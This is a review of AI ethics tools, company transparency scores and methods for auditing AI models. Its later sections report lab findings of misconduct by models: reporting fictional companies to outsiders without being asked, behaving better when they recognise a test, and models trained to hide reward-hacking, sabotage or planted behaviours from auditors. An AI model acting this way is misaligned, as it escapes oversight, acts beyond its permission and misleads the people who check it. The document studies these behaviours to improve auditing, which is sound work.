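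Having many tools available does not guarantee a useful one either. For example, a common kind of explanation describes what would have changed a decision. A bank whose system is biased against women could reject a woman for a mortgage and truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her with a much higher income, without mentioning her sex. There are usually many such explanations, and the bank chooses which one to give.

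Most of the methods were also hard to use. They came with little practical advice, and even free software often had thin documentation and took a lot of skill to use. The review did not measure how many developers used each tool. It also left out tools made for a single industry and probably missed private ones. But Morley and colleagues cite interviews at five companies in which developers knew that ethics might matter, though their employers seemed to give them no tools for dealing with it. Using the tools also takes time and money, so the first company to use them thoroughly could put itself at a disadvantage.

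Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, updated the 2019 grid. They removed any of its 106 tools and methods that were no longer available and added newer ones, such as a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST. They put the result on a website in a format that programmers already use for technical documentation, with a page for self-driving cars. In January 2024 they sent a survey about the site to 40 companies in that industry and received nine responses. The respondents found the site relatable but wanted more detail, precise instructions and examples. Nine responses are too few to represent the industry, but the complaint is much the same as the one Morley and colleagues made about the original tools.

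### Turning principles into a score

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid vague guidance by calculating how trustworthy an AI system is. It starts from seven requirements that an EU expert group published in 2019, including transparency, privacy and technical robustness. It splits each requirement into aspects and draws arrows between the aspects and the parts of the system they involve. It then applies two algorithms designed for web pages. PageRank gives a page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. TrustRank starts with pages that people have chosen as trustworthy and passes trust along their links.

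Papademas and colleagues present this as less subjective than asking companies to assess themselves, but people still draw the arrows and choose the trusted starting points. In one invented system, the researchers examined robustness through four aspects, including accuracy and reliability. Accuracy scored 0.18 when they marked those two as trusted, and 0 when they marked reliability and the system's fallback plan instead. The system was the same both times, and nobody had measured how often it made mistakes.

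The scores also cannot show whether one system is more trustworthy than another. TrustRank scales each system's scores to add up to one, so a dangerous system and a safe one have the same total. A high score means only that a part is well connected to things somebody already trusted. The scores could help an auditor decide which parts to examine first, but a customer who saw "accuracy: 0.18" would probably mistake it for a test result. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that connections alone cannot capture trustworthiness, and that they lacked detailed data on how real systems are built.

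### How principles feed into later rules

Principles are still useful. Morley and colleagues call the consensus on them fragile, but also a "necessary building block", because it gives people a shared vocabulary for stating what they expect of a system and judging what they get. A written code can also help an employee who wants to refuse an order, since it is easier to cite a rule than a personal objection.

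Principles can have most of their effect indirectly, as the example of medicine suggests. According to Mittelstadt, doctors seldom refer to high-level principles when treating a patient, and instead follow hospital policies and precedents that other people wrote with those principles in mind. If AI principles work this way, an experiment that shows a code of ethics to individual developers will miss most of their influence, and it would be better to study the rules and standards that followed.

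The EU expert group, for example, began its guidelines with four principles, including explicability, and derived the seven requirements from them. Papademas and colleagues recount that in 2020 the group turned the requirements into a checklist called ALTAI, which companies can use to assess their own systems.

Explicability is too vague to audit, but the guidelines make it more specific by including traceability, which requires developers to document the datasets and processes behind a system's decisions. An auditor can ask to see that documentation, but someone still has to specify how complete it must be. A company that fills in the checklist itself can decide that its records are good enough.

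## How transparent are the companies that endorse transparency?

Most AI guidelines mention transparency, and researchers have measured companies' transparency more thoroughly than their adherence to any other principle. In 2025, 10 of 13 leading developers disclosed less than half of the information covered by the main survey of the subject.

Leaders of AI companies still endorse transparency. In September 2026, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company wanted to be "extremely transparent". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, quotes both and suggests that their companies start by publishing how much computing power they use to train their models, since they already have the figures.

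### How the index works

The survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published three times since October 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that developers can build many products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, from December 2025. The team has apparently not yet published one for 2026.

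The index has 100 questions, called indicators, and a company earns one point for each answer that satisfies a written rule. The 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, including data, labour and computing power. The 30 model indicators cover the model's design, capabilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover how people use the model and how the company monitors and restricts that use. Every point counts equally, so publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did, earns as much credit as naming the main sources of licensed training data, which only IBM did.

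For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to report on their own disclosures, and seven agreed. The team wrote the reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out, searching websites, technical papers and regulatory filings with the help of an AI agent. For the average company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, so the researchers had to check everything it found.

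Two researchers then scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89 per cent of the time and settled the remaining 138 cases by discussion. Each company saw its provisional scores and could dispute them or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's result therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering.

The scoring rules are strict. To earn the point for data size, for example, a company must state how much data it used to train the model, in a suitable unit such as words or images, with a separate figure for each type of data. One significant figure is precise enough. The model answer gives 3 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), a million images and 500,000 hours of audio. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), one of the company reports behind the previous edition, records a point for IBM's answer of 2.5 trillion tokens.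 In 2025, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives it no point. Scorers compare the company's statement with the rule, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to count the tokens.

### What companies keep to themselves

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72, and AI21 Labs scored 66. Seven companies scored between 26 and 46, Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

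Companies were most secretive about their training data. On average, they earned 15 per cent of the points for describing its size, languages, subject matter and accessibility, and 31 per cent for explaining how they acquired it. They earned 25 per cent for data on how people use their models and 26 per cent for computing power. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they used for the final training run. Outsiders can estimate the figure for other models, but Bachler warns that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

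Companies disclose more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, while four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Even the capability results are hard to interpret, because no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions may do well without having the skill the test is meant to measure.

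Many developers publish a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose, training and limitations, but a card may contain little information. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points in 2025 for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, although many of the companies surveyed publish a model card or technical report. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model would probably need the sections on limitations and evaluation most.

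### Did transparency really decline?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The first two editions asked the same questions but used different methods. In 2023 the team scored only what it could find in public. In 2024 it asked companies for reports, and they revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The public did learn more in 2024, largely because the team requested these reports.

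The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the companies, the questions and how the team gathered some of the answers all changed. The table shows eight of the nine companies that appear in both of the last two editions. The score of the ninth, AI21 Labs, fell by fewer than ten points to 66.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
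| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |

(The paper also gives lower 2025 scores for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, but only the ones in the table fit its overall average.)

The nine returning companies fell by about six points on average, roughly a third of the 17-point drop in the overall average. The rest came from changes in which companies the team scored. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5, which lowered the 2025 mean from 49 to 41. The five developers that left the index had also scored above average in 2024. Among the nine returning companies, seven lost about 14 points on average, while IBM and Writer made large gains.

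Some of those losses may reflect harder questions. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while the team adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but it must now list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data instead of all of them. Nobody has rescored the 2025 disclosures against the old questions, so it is impossible to say how many points companies lost because of the new ones. IBM and Writer still improved their scores under the new questions.

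According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 to 30 per cent. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Reports written by the index's team scored about half as high as those written by companies, partly because companies can disclose facts that the team could not find by searching. But the companies that did not submit reports also seem to be less open in general, since they averaged 3.5 points, against 4.6 for those that did, on six indicators that depend on something public, such as a change log.

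Individual companies' answers provide the clearest evidence of regression. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much data it had used to train its model (1.2 trillion tokens), along with its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its newer model. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, which it had previously identified as Microsoft Azure. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no similar list for Llama 4. It also stopped disclosing how many chips it had used, giving only their type and the total hours they ran. Customers choosing a current model from these companies therefore know less about it, although the disclosures about older models remain. These cases show that some companies became more secretive, but they do not prove that transparency across the industry fell by 17 points.

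### What has happened since

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers a narrower subject: what developers publish about the effects of their models after release. The non-profit reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports concerning 13 developers, and assessed the developers' progress since 2025 on four practices. According to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), it divided these practices into 19 processes.

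The leading developers made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models. They made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations and in sharing user feedback and research on social effects. The other developers made only limited progress in reporting incidents. The summary rates their progress in sharing usage information as limited in one table and moderate in another, so it is unclear how far behind they are on this.

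This is consistent with the index, because a company can make progress and still disclose very little. The two samples also differ. Nine developers are in both, but Partnership on AI did not assess xAI or Midjourney, which had the lowest scores in the index. Partnership on AI also found large gaps despite the progress. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur. For instance, developers report sexual abuse images of children, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

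### Does a high score mean responsible conduct?

A company can score points by disclosing bad conduct. One indicator covers how much a developer's data workers are paid, where they live and what protections they have. The example answer includes contractors in Kenya who earn 15,000 shillings a month, and a developer would get the point whether or not that wage is fair. A developer can even get the point by admitting that it doesn't know its workers' conditions. Anthropic did not get it, despite publishing standards for its data workers' wellbeing, because it did not disclose their pay.

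Anthropic raises a related objection in its answers about licensed data, arguing that disclosing the sources would not necessarily make development more responsible. That is true, but without disclosure outsiders are much less likely to find out whether it was responsible. For example, a publisher cannot dispute a developer's claim to hold a licence if it does not know about the claim.

Commercial interest also explains some of the high scores. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build products on a model and so have reason to ask how it was made. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* gives ethical and business reasons for the company's openness, and quotes a researcher whose pitch to customers is "Here is how the sausage is made". IBM was also good at answering the questions, and formatted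 almost all its disclosures like the example answers. Wan and colleagues declare that Stanford's AI centres have partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the scores.

Other researchers try to grade conduct directly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concludes that even the strongest performers lack concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Its grades involve more judgement than the transparency scores because assessors must decide whether a safeguard is good enough as well as whether a company has described it.

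### Why publication is not enough

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Google explained in its report that exact figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's design and data, could help competitors copy its approach or attackers reverse-engineer it. It also warned that disclosing data sources could help someone plant harmful material in them. The case for secrecy is even clearer for users' conversations, because publishing them to prove a claim about how people use a chatbot would violate users' privacy.

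But developers also have less admirable reasons for secrecy. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given reply protects a trade secret or just avoids embarrassment, but an examiner who sees the information in confidence can.

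Even complete disclosure would leave most people dependent on experts. A job applicant, for instance, could do little with a list of datasets. Even the index's researchers, working from written rules, initially disagreed on about one score in ten. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should first work out who will read a disclosure and what decisions it will inform. They cite Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers stop similar threats. Their point holds even though both have a stake in better disclosure, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it.

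Partnership on AI warns against companies telling governments more and the public less. An examiner can avoid this by keeping the evidence confidential but publishing the conclusion. This approach would suit the overlap between training data and test questions, which no developer adequately disclosed. An independent examiner could search the data for the questions and publish the percentage found, without releasing the data or the questions.

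## How is a model's behaviour audited?

Auditors can compare a model's results for different groups of people, change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes, or search for problems that nobody specified in advance. All three methods can work with black-box access, though some searches also use the model's internals.

### Comparing results between groups

An audit of a hiring tool often starts with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 40 men and 30 women, the ratio for women is 75 per cent. Under the four-fifths rule, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) treats a ratio of 80 per cent or lower as particularly concerning (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, 2024). The tool in this example falls below that threshold.

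It could still be bad luck. The tool selected 70 of 200 applicants, so if sex made no difference, the best estimate of anyone's chance of selection would be 35 per cent. Even then, luck would usually leave some gap between the two groups. The typical size of that gap, called the standard error, is:

√(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.067

The actual gap of 0.10 is about 1.5 times the standard error. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14 per cent of the time, and statisticians usually call a result significant only when that figure is below 5 per cent. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to 0.021. The gap is then 4.7 times the standard error, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

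| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Probability of so large a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 | 14% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.0003% |
| 4,000 of 10,000 | 3,800 of 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.4% |

The last row shows the opposite problem. A large employer's tool can comfortably pass the four-fifths rule even though it selects 200 fewer women than men and chance is an unlikely explanation. An auditor therefore needs both the ratio, which measures the size of a disparity, and the significance test, which measures how confident the auditor can be that the disparity isn't due to chance.

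The ratio also depends on what counts as selection. Gaebler and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs on a scale from 1 to 5. If only a 5 counted, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and if a 3 was enough, the groups were nearly equal. Some of these estimates were imprecise, but an employer who chose the cut-off after seeing the results could probably get a favourable ratio.

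Even a precise ratio of selection rates does not show why the groups' rates differ. If the women in an applicant pool are better qualified than the men, a higher selection rate for women would not prove bias, and equal rates could mean that the tool is scoring the women too low.

When auditors know the right answers, they can compare a model's error rates between groups of people and find differences that a single figure for overall accuracy can hide. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Across the three products, the highest error rate was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

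Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, cite this as a case of public audits prompting companies to improve. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos supports that interpretation, but two companies are a small comparison group. Both audits used the same official portraits, so the results do not show how much the software improved on ordinary snapshots.

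### Changing only the protected trait

In paired testing, the auditor submits applications that are identical except for details that suggest a person's race or sex, such as the name. If the tool rates them differently, qualifications cannot be the reason. Social scientists call this method a correspondence experiment and have used it for at least fifty years to test human decision-makers in hiring, housing and other areas.

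Gaebler and colleagues audited language models by varying the apparent race and gender of job applicants. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, for a total of 6,408 applications. They changed names, titles and pronouns, replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, and removed other clues, such as a mention of a husband. They then gave each model the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

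The researchers also checked that the changes had worked by asking the models to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers usually matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time. The exceptions were mostly weaker models that gave no usable answer. Without this check, equal ratings might have meant only that a model had not identified the applicant's race or gender from the name.

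The audit covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. The racial disparities were smaller in Mistral's models. Developers have since replaced all eight models, but an auditor could run the same experiment on a current one.

Language models can respond differently to small changes in wording, so Gaebler and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 with different instructions. They had another model translate the instructions into a foreign language and back, which changed "teacher" to "educator", for example. They also left out the interviews, moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia, and told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines. The same general pattern appeared every time, so telling the model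 not to discriminate would not have solved the problem in this case.

The pattern may not hold for other jobs or applicants. Gaebler and colleagues cite one study that found similar disparities and two that found disparities in the opposite direction. An auditor therefore has to test the model on the task the employer will use it for.

A paired test can also miss bias that comes from details the test doesn't change. Suppose a tool deletes every name and pronoun before rating an application. It would pass a test that changed only names and pronouns, but it could still penalise a job history or dialect more common in one group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, the impact ratios changed relatively little, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. Even when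 a tool passes a paired test, auditors therefore still need to compare its results between groups.

### Bias in everyday decisions

Most bias audits look at high-stakes decisions such as hiring, but people now also ask AI agents to book appointments and buy things for them. In 2026, Alexander and colleagues used a looser form of paired testing to look for bias in these everyday choices. They took activities from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their days, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a short scenario for each with two reasonable options. The model also invented 20 characters for each group, with groups that differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. It then played each character and chose an option.

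From 804 combinations of an activity and a trait, the researchers kept 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. For instance, only a quarter of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other ideological groups did. Every non-binary character at one event made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In almost half of the scenarios, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, which real groups of people rarely do. When the researchers gave 306 of the scenarios to models from Google and Alibaba, the groups ranked in the same order more than 92 per cent of the time.

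These results do not show how common such bias is. The researchers were looking for examples, and if a scenario showed no disparity, the model could rewrite it up to three times. They did not adjust their significance tests for the repeated attempts. Their characters also had different backgrounds and personalities, so the groups differed in more than the protected trait, unlike the applicants in the hiring experiment. A model playing a conservative character also may not behave like an assistant working for a conservative user.

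Someone has to decide which of the 506 examples to investigate first. The researchers showed pairs of cases to 500 American adults, who made 8,010 choices about which case more urgently needed review. On repeated pairs, participants agreed 52.9 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Their combined votes still placed 70 cases clearly above or below average in urgency, compared with 17 when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

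The public gave priority to high-stakes decisions and to cases where a whole group acted alike, but did not always recognise stereotypes. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it "definitely fits". People may overlook a stereotype because they believe it, so Alexander and colleagues recommend recording disagreements as well as the ranking, and including people from the groups concerned.

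### Searching with AI agents

Auditors can only compare groups or change a detail if they already suspect a particular problem. To look for unexpected behaviour, they can hold thousands of varied conversations with a model, which is too much work for people alone. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates most of it. An audit with Petri has five steps:

1. A researcher describes a situation to explore in ordinary language, such as an AI that monitors email at a fictional company and might resort to blackmail to protect its goals.
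2. An "auditor" model plans the test and invents the details.
3. The auditor talks to the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of any tools the model tries to use. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
4. A "judge" model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).
5. People read the most worrying transcripts.

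Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 of these descriptions, known as seed instructions. In several conversations, models that discovered wrongdoing at a fictional company tried to report it to outsiders without being asked. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers then changed one part of the scenario at a time and found that models reported much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act.

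A search like this can miss anything that its scenarios do not bring out. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seed instructions to 181 and used two auditors and three judges, producing 1,086 scores for each model. Even so, the scores depend on which scenarios the researchers include, so they are useful for comparing models but do not show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. To investigate a suspected problem, auditors can use *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a related tool that generates many scenarios for one behaviour and measures how often it occurs and how severe it is.

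The judges also make mistakes. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, noted that judges often share an underlying model with the systems they score and may inherit its biases, such as favouring a certain style of answer. Using judges from several companies helps only if they do not all make the same errors. A judge's accuracy also depends on its instructions. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, labelled 65 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with different judges' scores. A judge that scored one trait at a time agreed more closely with the hand labels than Petri's standard judge, which scores every trait at once.

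Anthropic's first results from Petri, its AI test tool, ranked its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the company transferred development of the tool to an independent non-profit in May 2026. Anthropic said this would help people see the results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

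### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic cautioned that comparisons with Sonnet 4.5 were difficult because that model tended to speculate about whether it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and the audit will then make it look safer than it is.

Researchers have two ways to measure whether a model can tell an audit from real use. They can count how often the model's output mentions that it may be in a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that, in earlier research, some models did this in 17 to 21 per cent of audits. The true figure could be higher, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Researchers can also give the model a transcript of an audit and one of real use, and ask which is more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. In one earlier set of Petri audits,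 models picked it about 5 per cent of the time.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code. In audits designed to tempt models to cheat on a task, this raised the figure from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The models cheated about as often as before, which suggests that recognising the test had not made them cheat less in this case.

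Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of each message. A copy of the model under test criticised the drafts and chose the one that looked most like real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked the audit as more realistic 26 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent, but GPT-5.5 did so only 6 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent. Running the test inside real coding software also helped, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

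More realistic audits also found different problems. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's most worrying behaviour was often drastic, such as emailing a regulator about documented wrongdoing when it had no human to turn to. The realistic audits never created that situation, and the model's score improved. Sonnet 4.6's score got worse, as it had refused openly harmful requests but went along with some that the auditor had hidden in routine work. When the researchers instead spent a similar amount of computing power on longer audits with more attempts, they found more misconduct, but the conversations were less realistic.

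A realistic test can also be too subtle. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote its seed instructions and added a filter for implausible messages, which together roughly halved the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion of being tested. But the changes often placed the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation, among mundane material, and some models missed it. A good score may therefore only mean that the model didn't notice the opportunity.

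### Testing auditors with planted flaws

If an audit finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. To test how good auditors are, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether people or AI agents can find it without being told what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026). The fourth team had access to neither the model's weights nor its training data.

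People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same model to AI agents in 2025. A single agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. The most important tools were a search of the training data and methods for inspecting the model's internals, so access to more than the model's answers helped a great deal in this game. These rates may be too high because Anthropic had developed the agents on this game.

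AuditBench covers many more flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it could submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if another AI judged any of them correct.

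| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Many unfinished texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Many answers that the investigator starts and the model finishes | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
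| Adjusting the model's internals to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The best tools also require the user to write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format, which the public chat window normally does not allow.

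White-box tools, which inspect a model's internals, raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools made the investigator slightly worse on models with the stronger training. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite another experiment in which black-box access did not allow auditors to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

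Extra evidence can also mislead an investigator. After reading Petri's summaries, the AI investigator talked to the model about a third as often, and in half of the runs where it read them, it pursued suspicions taken from the summaries, such as that the model desired self-preservation. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

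People can sometimes make better use of audit transcripts than automated summaries do. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated audit, a researcher correctly identified all five models within two hours. The automated report and scores alone exposed only one saboteur. The automated judges had usually flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores obscured it because all five models often misbehaved in more ordinary ways. The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

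Auditors also need to avoid false alarms. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this on 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They planted a flaw in 24 of them, such as making a known risk factor appear protective. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that could see only the predictions, examined each model three times. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, and the three misses were all on the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

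GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60 per cent failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those described something that was in the model but was too small to pass, while 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find. Models without a planted flaw received longer lists of problems than models with one. A hospital using such an auditor would therefore need to check each report, although the planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful runs. A simple purpose-built program found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, so the experiment does not show how well it would find an unexpected one.

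Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually add them through brief extra training on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may change a small and easily readable part of the model. A flaw that develops gradually from billions of examples may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that tools that help with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones.

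The training method affects audit results. In AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 51 per cent on the easiest type of model to 22 per cent on the hardest, even though both types had the same 14 behaviours. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) notes that some models may also have shown their behaviour more strongly than others, but reports that the training method still has a strong effect when researchers control for this.

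Planted flaws can be harder to find than those that arise unintentionally, because a model can also be trained not to confess to them. AuditBench models that had learned from documents at first admitted to their behaviour in about half of the tests designed to draw it out. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained them against confessing, and the stronger method reduced this to about 2 per cent. A hiring model that favours one group has usually had no such training, and an auditor may be able to find its bias by comparing a few thousand decisions.

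## What makes an audit's conclusion trustworthy?

Most people who rely on an audit see only its conclusion. Whether they should believe it depends on what the auditor checked for, what the auditor could see, whether the auditor could safely report bad news, and how much of the company's account the auditor accepted without checking.

### Criteria fixed in advance

An auditor who picks the pass mark after seeing the results can often find one that the client meets, as the GPT-3.5 hiring ratings showed. Lam and colleagues try to prevent this with a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor checks a system against a list of conditions drawn from a law or standard and reports whether it meets them. The list is public and standardised, so readers can see what the system passed and compare different auditors' work. Lam and colleagues also want auditors to have standard training and accreditation,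 and to publish at least part of their results. All six list an affiliation with BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a commercial interest in the idea.

An open-ended assessment starts from a broader question, such as how a hiring tool could harm applicants. It might reveal that the tool marks down people who took time off to care for a parent, which nobody had thought to put on a list of criteria. But it ends in a ranking of risks, which the company can promise to work on without having failed anything. A criterion audit could miss the problem with career breaks, but it forces a pass-or-fail decision on everything its list covers. A regulator could sensibly use open-ended assessments to find out what belongs on that list.

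The criteria should also settle who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that begins with a presumption, much as a criminal trial does. The auditor abandons the presumption only if the evidence against it passes a threshold. Take again the tool that selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, with an impact ratio of 0.75. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is:

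√(0.7/30 + 0.6/40) ≈ 0.196

When a small employer's hiring tool is audited, the result can depend more on what the law presumes than on the tool. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.75, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.51 to 1.10. If the law presumes that the tool treats men and women equally, it passes, because the auditor cannot rule out a true ratio of 1. The same tool fails if the law presumes it is unfair until the employer shows a ratio above 0.8. A tool that selected exactly 35 men and 35 women would also fail under that presumption, because 200 applicants are too few to rule out a true ratio of 0.69.

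Clear criteria can still cover the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways AI creates risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York's hiring law, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A narrow audit may even be worse than none if a company can use it to reassure customers about things the auditor never examined.

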